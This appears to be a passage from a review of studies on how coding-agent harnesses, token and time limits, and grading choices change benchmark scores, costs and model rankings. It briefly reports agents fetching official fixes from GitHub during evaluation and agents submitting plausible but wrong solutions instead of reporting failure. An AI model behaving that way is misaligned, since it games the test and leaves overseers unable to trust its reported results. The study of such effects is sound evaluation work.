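A controlled experiment gives a more favourable picture of planning than the anecdotal run with the four-step plan. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the loop fixed and switched the written plan on and off. With the plan, weaker models kept going long enough to attempt an edit, which raised both their success rate and their cost. Stronger models succeeded about as often with or without the plan, but with it they did less unnecessary checking after the edit, so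 their runs were cheaper.

### Shortening old results and interrupting loops

METR's test replaced whole harnesses, while *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) changed only how one harness managed a long run. In the control version, the model received the full conversation at every turn, and the run stopped when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. The other version had three additions.

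The most important context-management rule shortened old tool results. Once the text sent to the model filled half the context window, the harness kept the four newest results in full and showed only the beginning and end of older ones. The number of characters shown halved each time a result's age doubled. In one run, the model eventually saw only 512 characters of a 26,684-character result, though the harness kept the complete result on file.

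A second rule checked for stalled work, such as a command that kept failing or repeated reading without an edit, and prompted the model to try something else. The harness also corrected or blocked a few predictable mistakes in commands. None of these measures required another model call.

Lewis ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 480 seconds per attempt:

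| Context window | Solved, control | Solved, managed | Failing tests repaired, control | Failing tests repaired, managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 28% | 49% |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 54% | 60% |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 69% | 69% |

Each percentage is the share of relevant failing tests that the patch fixed, averaged over tasks, so partial repairs count. Management raised the number of solved tasks by two thirds with the smallest window but made no difference to it with the largest. The control version solved 59 more tasks with the largest window than with the smallest, and management made up 29 of that difference without enlarging the window.

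The same settings helped three other open models with a window of 20,480 tokens. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's increase could be chance. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, with a window of 49,152 tokens, Qwen3.6 went from 31 solved tasks to 72 out of 316.

Part of the improvement came from doing more work. With the smallest context window, the managed version took 6,517 turns, compared with 3,280 for the control, because it could continue after the control had run out of context. The managed version also used about 1.1 million tokens for each task it solved, compared with 0.9 million for the control. So the management helped mainly by letting the model work longer, and didn't make it more efficient.

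The control is also weaker than the software most people use, since Codex and Claude Code already shorten long conversations. A window of 20,480 tokens is very small. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone took up 16,600 tokens in Liu and Han's measurements. Lewis ran each version only once per task and did not test the additions separately, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the message about stalled work contributed.

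Fan and colleagues tested some of the mechanisms separately, using four models and context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Their harness could replace old tool results with short stubs, save the originals so that the model could retrieve them, or have the model summarise older parts of the conversation. These methods mattered most in small windows, mainly because they kept runs from overflowing the window. The most efficient arrangement used stubs first and added summaries only if the record was still too long. Models rarely retrieved the saved originals, and having that option didn't improve their accuracy.

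Preventing an overflow doesn't always lead to a solved task. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with no context management, on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Eleven runs overflowed, but the model solved only three of those eleven tasks in two other harnesses, counting a success in either one. It would probably have failed the other eight without an overflow, and the record grew long because it was failing.

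### Similar scores at different costs

A harness can use far more tokens without solving many more tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses. The 8-point gap was with MiniMax, which passed 38% of tasks in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. Only that gap came close to statistical significance.

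The reported number of tokens used per solved task, including tokens used on failures, differed by a factor of about 40. With Qwen, Goose used 28,000, OpenHands 841,000 and OpenCode 1.15 million. All three took a similar number of turns, so the difference had to come from the tokens recorded per turn.

That factor of 40 is probably too large. Based on the pass rate and the average number of turns, Goose used about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, compared with roughly 26,000 for OpenCode. Every call has to include the instructions, the task and the record so far, and 750 tokens would hardly cover the instructions. Goose's counter probably omits most of the text the harness resends each turn. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one likely cause. OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens in the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable. OpenCode used 1.4 times as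 many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

Vats and Golev also sorted the failed runs by cause:

| Harness and model | Stopped when stuck | Accepted a wrong solution | Out of time | Out of turns | Hung or crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
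| OpenCode, MiniMax | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The clearest pattern was that OpenHands, with either model, seldom stopped when stuck and was the only harness that accepted wrong solutions. An agent that reports failure is easier to supervise than one that submits a plausible but wrong solution.

Vats and Golev describe running out of time as OpenCode's characteristic failure, but the counts support this less well. With Qwen, OpenCode ran out of time no more often than OpenHands, and with both models it more often stopped when stuck. OpenCode had no turn limit, while the other two harnesses had to stop after 40 turns, so some of its slow runs reached the 900-second time limit when they would have hit the turn limit in another harness.

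Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found even larger cost differences in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching from the leaderboard's general-purpose harness to one designed for a particular benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold reduction would equal about two years of progress.

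They also found that harnesses explain more of the variation in accuracy than models do, after allowing for cost and differences between benchmarks. But most of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark, and specialised designs may be so closely fitted to it that they would do worse elsewhere. All the comparisons also depend on the general-purpose harness used as the baseline, and a more economical baseline would make the savings look smaller.

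On GAIA, a specialised research harness made some models cheaper and more accurate and others worse. But on ScienceAgentBench, a harness that has the model debug its own work consistently improved accuracy and lowered cost.

### How limits turn slowness into failure

Evaluators need to limit each run because a stuck agent could continue indefinitely, but any limit risks failing agents that are merely slow. *SpecPath* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore treats the budget as part of the system it tests. It repeats a run when the model's provider fails to respond, but not when the agent is too slow.

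In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents wrote automated tests for existing software, and a longer time limit sharply increased the share of tests that ran. With less time, the agents often couldn't finish the cycle of writing a test, running it and fixing it. The extra time did much less to improve how faithfully the tests imitated the real software's behaviour.

Sometimes the systems being compared have different time limits. *MathlibPR* (2026) allowed Codex 900 seconds per item and Claude Code only 300, and discarded any partial output. No Codex run that finished took more than 300 seconds, so the extra time probably didn't help Codex. But this doesn't show how many of Claude Code's unfinished runs would have succeeded with more time.

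Counting only finished tasks to correct for timeouts can overstate a system's success rate. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) reports high success rates on finished tasks but warns that those tasks may have been the easier ones. If a system finishes 40 easy tasks out of 100 and passes 36, its success rate on finished tasks is 90%, but that rate is little evidence of how it would do on the other 60.

Some limits are hard to notice, such as OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens per response in Liu and Han's experiments. With Qwen3.8-27B, this limit ended 34 runs, usually before the agent had changed any file, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code reached its own limit in 52 runs with the same model, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one run to the limit.

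Attempts to fix this problem had uncertain effects. Liu and Han gave OpenCode the same instruction to continue and reran 41 of the affected tasks. The success rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could be chance. On a larger group of affected tasks, successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 when the limit was raised to 131,000 tokens, just short of statistical significance. Many runs that the limit had cut off the first time were not cut off when repeated, so a count of the original failures overstates the limit's effect.

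*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a token limit in a randomised experiment. A small open model repaired short Python programs, with 544 runs under each condition. The main limit allowed 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. It reduced the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%, but also cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Without this limit, a quarter of the runs continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs used most of the tokens in that condition. The limit therefore saved tokens mainly by ending runs that would have failed anyway, but it also ended some that would have succeeded.

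Telling the model about the limit didn't help. It succeeded in 57.9% of runs when the instructions stated the limit, and in 60.7% when they contained an irrelevant sentence of the same length. With neither sentence, the rate was 53.5%, so without the irrelevant sentence as a control, stating the limit would have appeared to raise the success rate by more than 4 points. This makes it a little doubtful that METR's messages about remaining tokens helped Codex and Claude Code much, although larger models on much longer tasks may well make better use of them.

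### Success at every budget

Instead of choosing one limit, an evaluator can report the success rate at many. The curve is simple to calculate:

S(b) = tasks solved using at most b tokens / all tasks

Agent systems that score the same without a token limit can score very differently with one. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 82.7% of 445 SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code, 82.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 82.9% in OpenCode. When Liu and Han then counted every run that had produced more than about 7,900 tokens of output as a failure, the scores fell to 53.5% for Claude Code, 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent and 49.2% for OpenCode. An evaluator who had set that limit from the start might have reported a 20-point advantage for Claude Code over mini-SWE-agent, while one who set no limit would have reported a tie, and each result would be correct for the budget used.

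*CheckerBench* (2026) reports results for seven models in three harnesses at time limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and counts unfinished runs as failures. A reader who needs an answer within 20 minutes can look up the score at that limit, and one who can wait an hour can check whether the score was still rising at 50 minutes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, plots such curves for 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens. Published tests often allow far fewer, such as 64,000 on Humanity's Last Exam and 1 million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores on both kept rising well beyond those published limits, as they did on Terminal-Bench, while other benchmarks gained less.

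Newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore make progress between model generations look slower than it is.

Part of these gains came from letting the models submit repeatedly. In one condition, the model was told after each attempt whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first success. The date-library agent gets similar feedback from its failing test, but a person asking a hard medical question usually has none. McFadyen and colleagues also ran the five benchmarks without this feedback and found that the feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

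A curve can level off because a turn cap or a timeout ended the runs before they had used their tokens, rather than because the model reached its limit. A larger token budget would not raise the curve in that case. Curves calculated from finished runs have another weakness, because an agent with a smaller token budget might have worked differently. METR noticed that some of its curves rose suddenly at the end, where the harness reminded the agent to submit before its tokens ran out. With a smaller budget, that reminder would have come earlier, and the agent would probably have submitted a correct answer in time in some runs that the calculation counts as failures.

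## What happens when only the harness is changed

Studies that change the harness but keep the model fixed get very different results. Some of the variation comes from token budgets, since two harnesses can tie at one budget and be 20 points apart at another, but budgets don't explain all of it. On a benchmark of scientific reproduction, changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. On several hundred software repair tasks, two very different harnesses were 0.2 points apart on average across four models. Much of the disagreement comes from small samples and from handicaps in the lower-scoring harness, but a few combinations of model and harness do work much better than others.

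### Unequal tools on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace gave 139 GAIA questions to five models, three times each, in three harnesses. The first was a plain ReAct loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner breaks up the question, an actor works on the pieces with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without using tools, and a fresh call then carries it out.

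The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions, with the gaps in percentage points. The last column compares only the two harnesses with a planner.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, all three | Gap, planners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
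| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

The study's headline gap of 28 points for Opus is probably too large. It leaves out attempts that crashed because Anthropic's software couldn't read an error code from Anthropic's API. Opus lost 43 of 258 attempts this way in Planner-Actor-Rater and none in ReAct. Counting the crashes as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Starace traced the fault to runs in which the harness had trimmed earlier web addresses from the record. Those were presumably long runs on difficult questions, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

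The ReAct harness also had different tools. It gave the model a web browser to operate, while both planner harnesses gave it the same search tool and text editor. Opus scored almost the same with either planner. Most of the gap between its ReAct and planner scores could come from the tools or from having any planner at all, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

Haiku's 26-point difference is much better evidence that the design of the loop matters, because it comes from harnesses with identical tools. Haiku did badly when it had to write a complete plan in advance, with no rater to catch a wrong answer. Gemini did 11 points better with that same design. The design's effect therefore depended on the model, and no fixed correction for "a good harness" could remove that interaction.

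Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off, which may have made a separate planner more useful than usual. *What Does a Harness Buy?* offers weak evidence for this. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell 11 points in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. They used only 45 tasks, so the 11-point drop amounts to five tasks.

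### CORE-Bench: a new harness and a corrected answer key

CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce results from published papers, given the code and data. Its maintainers, who also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tested every model in their own harness, CORE-Agent. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent them much better results from a harness built on Claude Code. They checked the results and, within days, published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% in a week.

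The new harness accounts for the rise from 42% to 78%, and corrected grading accounts for the rest of the increase. The answer key based its tolerance for small variations on the spread of three manual runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the spread was zero, so the program marked an answer wrong for a tiny rounding difference. Some questions were also ambiguous. The maintainers accepted Opus's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

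They describe regrading only the answers from Claude Code, and CORE-Agent may have lost points to the same grading errors. Those errors can't explain much of the difference. The published percentages imply 45 tasks, of which Opus solved 19 in CORE-Agent. Even with credit for all eight regraded tasks, Opus in CORE-Agent would have 27 out of 44, or 61%, which is still 34 percentage points behind its score in Claude Code.

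The swap had very different effects on other Claude models. These scores, which the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page also lists for the new harness, come from before the regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

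In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.1, which suggests the harness was limiting the newer model's performance. The maintainers aren't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4's gain doesn't fit either explanation very well, though it was only six tasks.

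Either explanation would make CORE-Agent a poor baseline for Opus 4.5, even though the maintainers had built it for this benchmark. OpenClaw's 19% with a minimal adapter in Claw-SWE-Bench is a clearer case of the same problem. The API connecting a harness to a model can also cause it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on τ-bench differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own API and the standard OpenAI-style one. An evaluator who tested two harnesses through different APIs could easily mistake that gap for a difference between the harnesses.

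### Swapping the harness and rerunning it

A gap of a few points between harnesses may just be noise, because the same system's score varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, whom Liu and Han cite, ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and scores for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most harness comparisons include only one run of each combination of model and harness, so their results can't separate this noise from an effect of the harness.

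Liu and Han, at Shandong University, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran many of the combinations unchanged as a baseline for comparison. The next table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified were passed in a single run. Annotators had expected each of these tasks to take a person at least an hour.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
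|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

No harness consistently outperforms the others. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, or about six of the 45, the same share as rerunning the agent with nothing changed. Swapping the model changed the outcome of 26%. The agents also edited much the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

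Most of these changes cancel out, because some tasks go from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Suppose two systems are equally good, a share f of n tasks changes outcome between them, and each change is equally likely to go either way. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about

√(f / n)

With f at 13%, this is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. Chance alone often produces differences up to twice that size, so a 10-point gap between single runs on the hardest tasks means very little. If CORE-Bench runs are about as repeatable, chance could easily explain the 9-point loss for Opus 4.1 but not the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5.

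Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so noise is also a poor explanation for these results. These are the largest differences Epoch AI found, so a typical swap would change the score less.

Liu and Han ran four of their models on the other, mostly easier, tasks in SWE-bench Verified and could score 445 of them. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code was 0.2 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This rules out an average gap of more than about a point between an elaborate commercial product and a harness whose only tool is a command line. The estimates for single models are less precise. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the interval lay within 5 points of zero.

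A single run can be misleading, even with 445 tasks. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have been statistically significant if that had been the only run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some differences held up. On the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, partly because it doesn't prompt the model to continue after a cut-off response. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes the first version of the study, which covered only five models and found OpenCode's deficit but not its lead. A reader of that version could reasonably have concluded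 that OpenCode was the worst of the three.

Web access could have created a much larger effect. In the group's early runs, agents could reach the internet, and in 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the official repair from GitHub. Of the scored attempts that did so, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. A harness with web search would have looked far better than one without it, even if it was no better at repairing software. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off the network.

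Costs differed more than scores did, but again only for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, though Claude Code had no detectable advantage in passes. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. A harness with shorter instructions isn't always cheaper. mini-SWE-agent sends the shortest, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it cost slightly more than Claude Code because the model took 141 steps instead of 104.

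Other groups have found a similar pattern. In Vats and Golev's experiment, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, while reported token use differed far more. Dickson also describes HarnessTax, a study from Berkeley and Arena that ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi, with three attempts at each of 60 tasks. Changing the harness shifted pass rates by only a few points but changed cost a lot.

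### Vendor harnesses and a neutral one

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage to running a model in its own developer's harness, although the gain on CORE-Bench might suggest one. Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* (2026) also found no advantage on 80 private coding tasks. Those tasks came from unpublished code and recent programming contests, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

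Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, then ran both in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with models from many providers. Each system tried each task twice. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's software than in deepagents (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in Codex than in deepagents (−4.4 to +6.9). Neither vendor's harness has a clear advantage over deepagents, but the real difference could be several points for either model.

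To choose the 80 tasks, Arjmandi first ran 256 in the two vendor harnesses and kept all 24 on which the two systems disagreed. Those 24 made up 9% of the original set but 30% of the final one. Overrepresenting them makes the comparison more sensitive, but the average gap might be different on ordinary work.

For Opus, the near-tie combines two large differences in opposite directions. On the 61 tasks from real code repositories, it solved 38% in Anthropic's harness and 47% in deepagents. On the 19 contest problems, it solved 84% and 61%. Weighting the two gaps by the number of tasks gives the average again, apart from rounding:

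(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

If contest problems had made up half of the tasks, the same results would have put Anthropic's harness about 7 points ahead. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the scores, and 19 tasks is a small sample. The pattern would be unlikely if task type made no difference (p = 0.003), but that calculation can't account for other ways of splitting the tasks that might have looked just as striking. GPT-5.5 didn't show the pattern. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses, and its scores on repository tasks differed by less than 2 points.

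The treatment of timeouts changes the result more than the choice of harness does. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and tested whatever patch existed. Across all the systems in the study, including two with cheaper models, 81 graded runs hit the limit, and 22 of them already had a passing patch. In such a run, the agent may have fixed the date library and still be rechecking its work when time runs out.

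With Opus, deepagents hit the time limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those had a passing patch. Anthropic's harness hit it once. Arjmandi counted a passing patch as a success even if the run timed out, so the scores measure whether the agent produced a correct repair, not whether it finished in time. A design document from June had specified that timeouts would count as failures. Under that rule, deepagents would have fallen from 50% to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by nearly 6 points instead of trailing by one.

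Based on recorded usage, deepagents cost 1.2 times as much per solved task with GPT-5.5 and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus. The Opus figures are unreliable because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record, and the missing spending is large enough that deepagents may have cost less. An earlier version of the study reported ratios of 1.8 and 2.6, which Arjmandi withdrew after discovering that the software had counted deepagents' cached tokens twice.

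### Older systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard

Public leaderboards show much wider gaps between harnesses than these controlled experiments do. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025, only 61 of which had a single usable model label. Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median difference between the best and worst harness was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on the harness, a range of 29.8 percentage points.

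Selection could explain part of this. Each team decided what to submit, how much effort to spend and how closely to fit its harness to the benchmark. A strong entry may reflect months of tuning on these repositories, and the same harness might lose much of its lead elsewhere. Epoch AI also warns that adapting the harness to each model makes it easy to optimise for the test.

The range also grows with the number of harnesses, even if they are no more varied. If harness scores followed a bell curve, the expected range among nine would be about 2.6 times the expected difference between two. A 30-point range over nine harnesses is compatible with a typical difference of 11 or 12 points between any two. That is still large, about the same as the biggest difference Epoch AI found for GPT-5, which was 11 points.

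Repeat submissions provide a rough check. Five combinations of model and harness appeared more than once, and scores within each combination differed by 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. The median difference, 27 tasks, is 5.4 points. The largest came from three submissions of the harness epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Random variation can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the developers almost certainly changed the harness between submissions. Those three entries cover more than three quarters of the range for all nine harnesses.

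Liu and colleagues also found that the better harness depends on the model, even among these older systems. The ranking of epam-ai-run and another harness, Agentless, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with the gap between them shifting by a total of 15 points. This fits the variation in OpenCode's results in the Shandong experiments, but the leaderboard data can't show whether the harnesses caused the reversal or the teams had worked harder on one combination of harness and model.

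### Stronger models and longer tasks

Epoch AI believes that the harness matters more for weaker models. Haiku's results on GAIA fit this, as does the small spread for Claude Opus 5.5 in the Shandong experiments. The main exception is CORE-Bench, where the newest and strongest model gained the most from the change of harness. On GAIA, Starace predicted smaller gaps for stronger models but reported the opposite for the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap. That result depends heavily on the ReAct harness, which has different tools. Between the two planner designs, Haiku had by far the largest gap, though Gemini's 11-point gap shows that a strong model can still be sensitive to the harness.

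Strong models also have less room to improve on a benchmark. Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the larger Shandong set in all three harnesses, so a better harness could have added at most seven points. Harness effects will therefore seem to shrink as models approach a perfect score, even if a better harness would still help them on harder tasks.

There is only weak evidence that the harness has larger effects on longer tasks, even though it has more decisions to make in them. On the hardest Shandong tasks, the harnesses' scores, averaged over the seven models, differed by at most 1.5 points. Arjmandi's largest gap was on contest problems, which are short and self-contained. How close a task comes to filling the context window explains more than its length does. The changes that let Lewis's agent solve 72 tasks instead of 43 with a very small window made no difference with a large one.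 Long tasks can fill the window, but so can short ones with a few very large files.

### Safety benchmarks and the format of the question

Harnesses can affect measured safety as well as task completion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery and the refusal of harmful or harmless requests. The models answered directly through the API and in three harnesses, for 60,112 scored answers in total.

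Two of the harnesses, a ReAct loop and a design in which a second call criticises the first answer, each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points on average, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. In this design, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines them. The separate calls usually didn't receive the multiple-choice options, so they were answering open-ended questions.

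The format of a question can change the score by itself. Models appeared 4.8 points less biased and 19.6 points less prone to flattery when the same items had no answer options. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, since a program reads the multiple-choice answers and another model judges the open ones. In a separate test, Gringras kept the format constant and used a harness that gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were acceptable with this harness and 772 without it. On open questions, 837 were acceptable with it and 843 without it.

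These averages conceal large effects on individual models. On the flattery benchmark, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 score 18.8 points higher.

The small average effect of ReAct is also very weak evidence about agents that can delete files or spend money. The harness offered only a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad, and the models used a tool in 24% of the ReAct attempts for which Gringras had data. The other 76% were single calls with longer instructions. The result is therefore good evidence that such instructions don't make a model much less safe on these questions.

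## Ranking models and ranking complete systems

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in four harnesses on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, counting one run per task. Which model did better depended on the harness. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
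| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 33.5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 30 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 27.5 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.75 | 34 | 29.9 |

Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands and trails by 19 in Pi. If these scores vary between reruns as much as those in Liu and Han's tests, chance would typically shift the gap by about four tasks, so it probably doesn't explain a shift of 24.

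The harnesses differ, for example, in how they handle a command that never finishes. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and GPT-6 Astra adds one to more than half of its commands. Kimi K3, another model in the study, started an image editor without setting a limit. The editor waited for input, and the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. When Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, the harness returned a timeout error after 300 seconds, and Kimi then found the missing quit command and passed the task.

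A buyer choosing among these eight systems can use the table as it stands, because a rerun would probably leave Claude in OpenHands near the top and Claude in Pi at the bottom. Ranking the two models is harder, because the result depends on which harnesses the evaluator picked.

### Splitting up the differences between scores

GPT-6 Astra solved 8.25 more tasks than Claude on average, and systems in OpenHands solved 6 more than those in DeepSeek Harness. If the model and the harness each contributed a fixed amount, Claude in OpenHands would have solved 25.75 + 33.5 − 29.9, or about 29 tasks. It solved 36, and the difference of about 7 is the interaction between model and harness, mixed with some noise.

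The size of an interaction between a model and a harness depends on which other models are in the comparison. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. It calculated that GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher in Goose than its averages predicted, but only 1.9 points higher when the calculation excluded another model, Qwen3.8.

A *variance component* is the part of the variance (the typical squared distance from the average) in a set of results that comes from a single source, such as the models or the harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated these components from 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks, with all but about 900 of the runs, came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The other 13 benchmarks came from Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks.

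Their method, generalizability theory, comes from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether people would rank in the same order with different questions or examiners. Here the models replace the people, and the harnesses replace the examiners. Because each run either passes or fails, the group measured differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. On a task that an average model passes half the time, a model one unit above average passes 73% of the time.

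### The reliability formula

The reliability of a model ranking is the share of the variance in the models' scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. If every model attempts the same t tasks in each of h harnesses,

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance between models. MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, MH is the model-harness interaction, and R is the remaining noise.

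Suppose M and MH are both 1, MT is 2 and R is 3.29. The first three values are invented, but R is π²/3, a constant set by the logistic curve that Hardy and colleagues use.

| Harnesses | Tasks in each | Runs per model | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 + 0.02 + 1 + 0.033 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 + 0.002 + 1 + 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.008 | 0.78 |
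| 4 | 25 | 100 | 1 + 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.033 | 0.73 |

Using ten times as many tasks adds only 0.01, because it doesn't reduce the effect of the interaction. Spreading the original 100 runs over four harnesses adds 0.24.

As t grows, MT/t and R/(t × h) shrink towards zero, and the reliability approaches a ceiling of

M / (M + MH/h)

Adding more tasks cannot raise the ceiling. In this example, the ceiling is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four, and reaching 0.9 requires nine.

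These values are easier to interpret as the chance that the ranking puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If the scores follow bell curves, that chance is about 75% at a reliability of 0.49 and about 85% at 0.78, compared with 50% for guessing.

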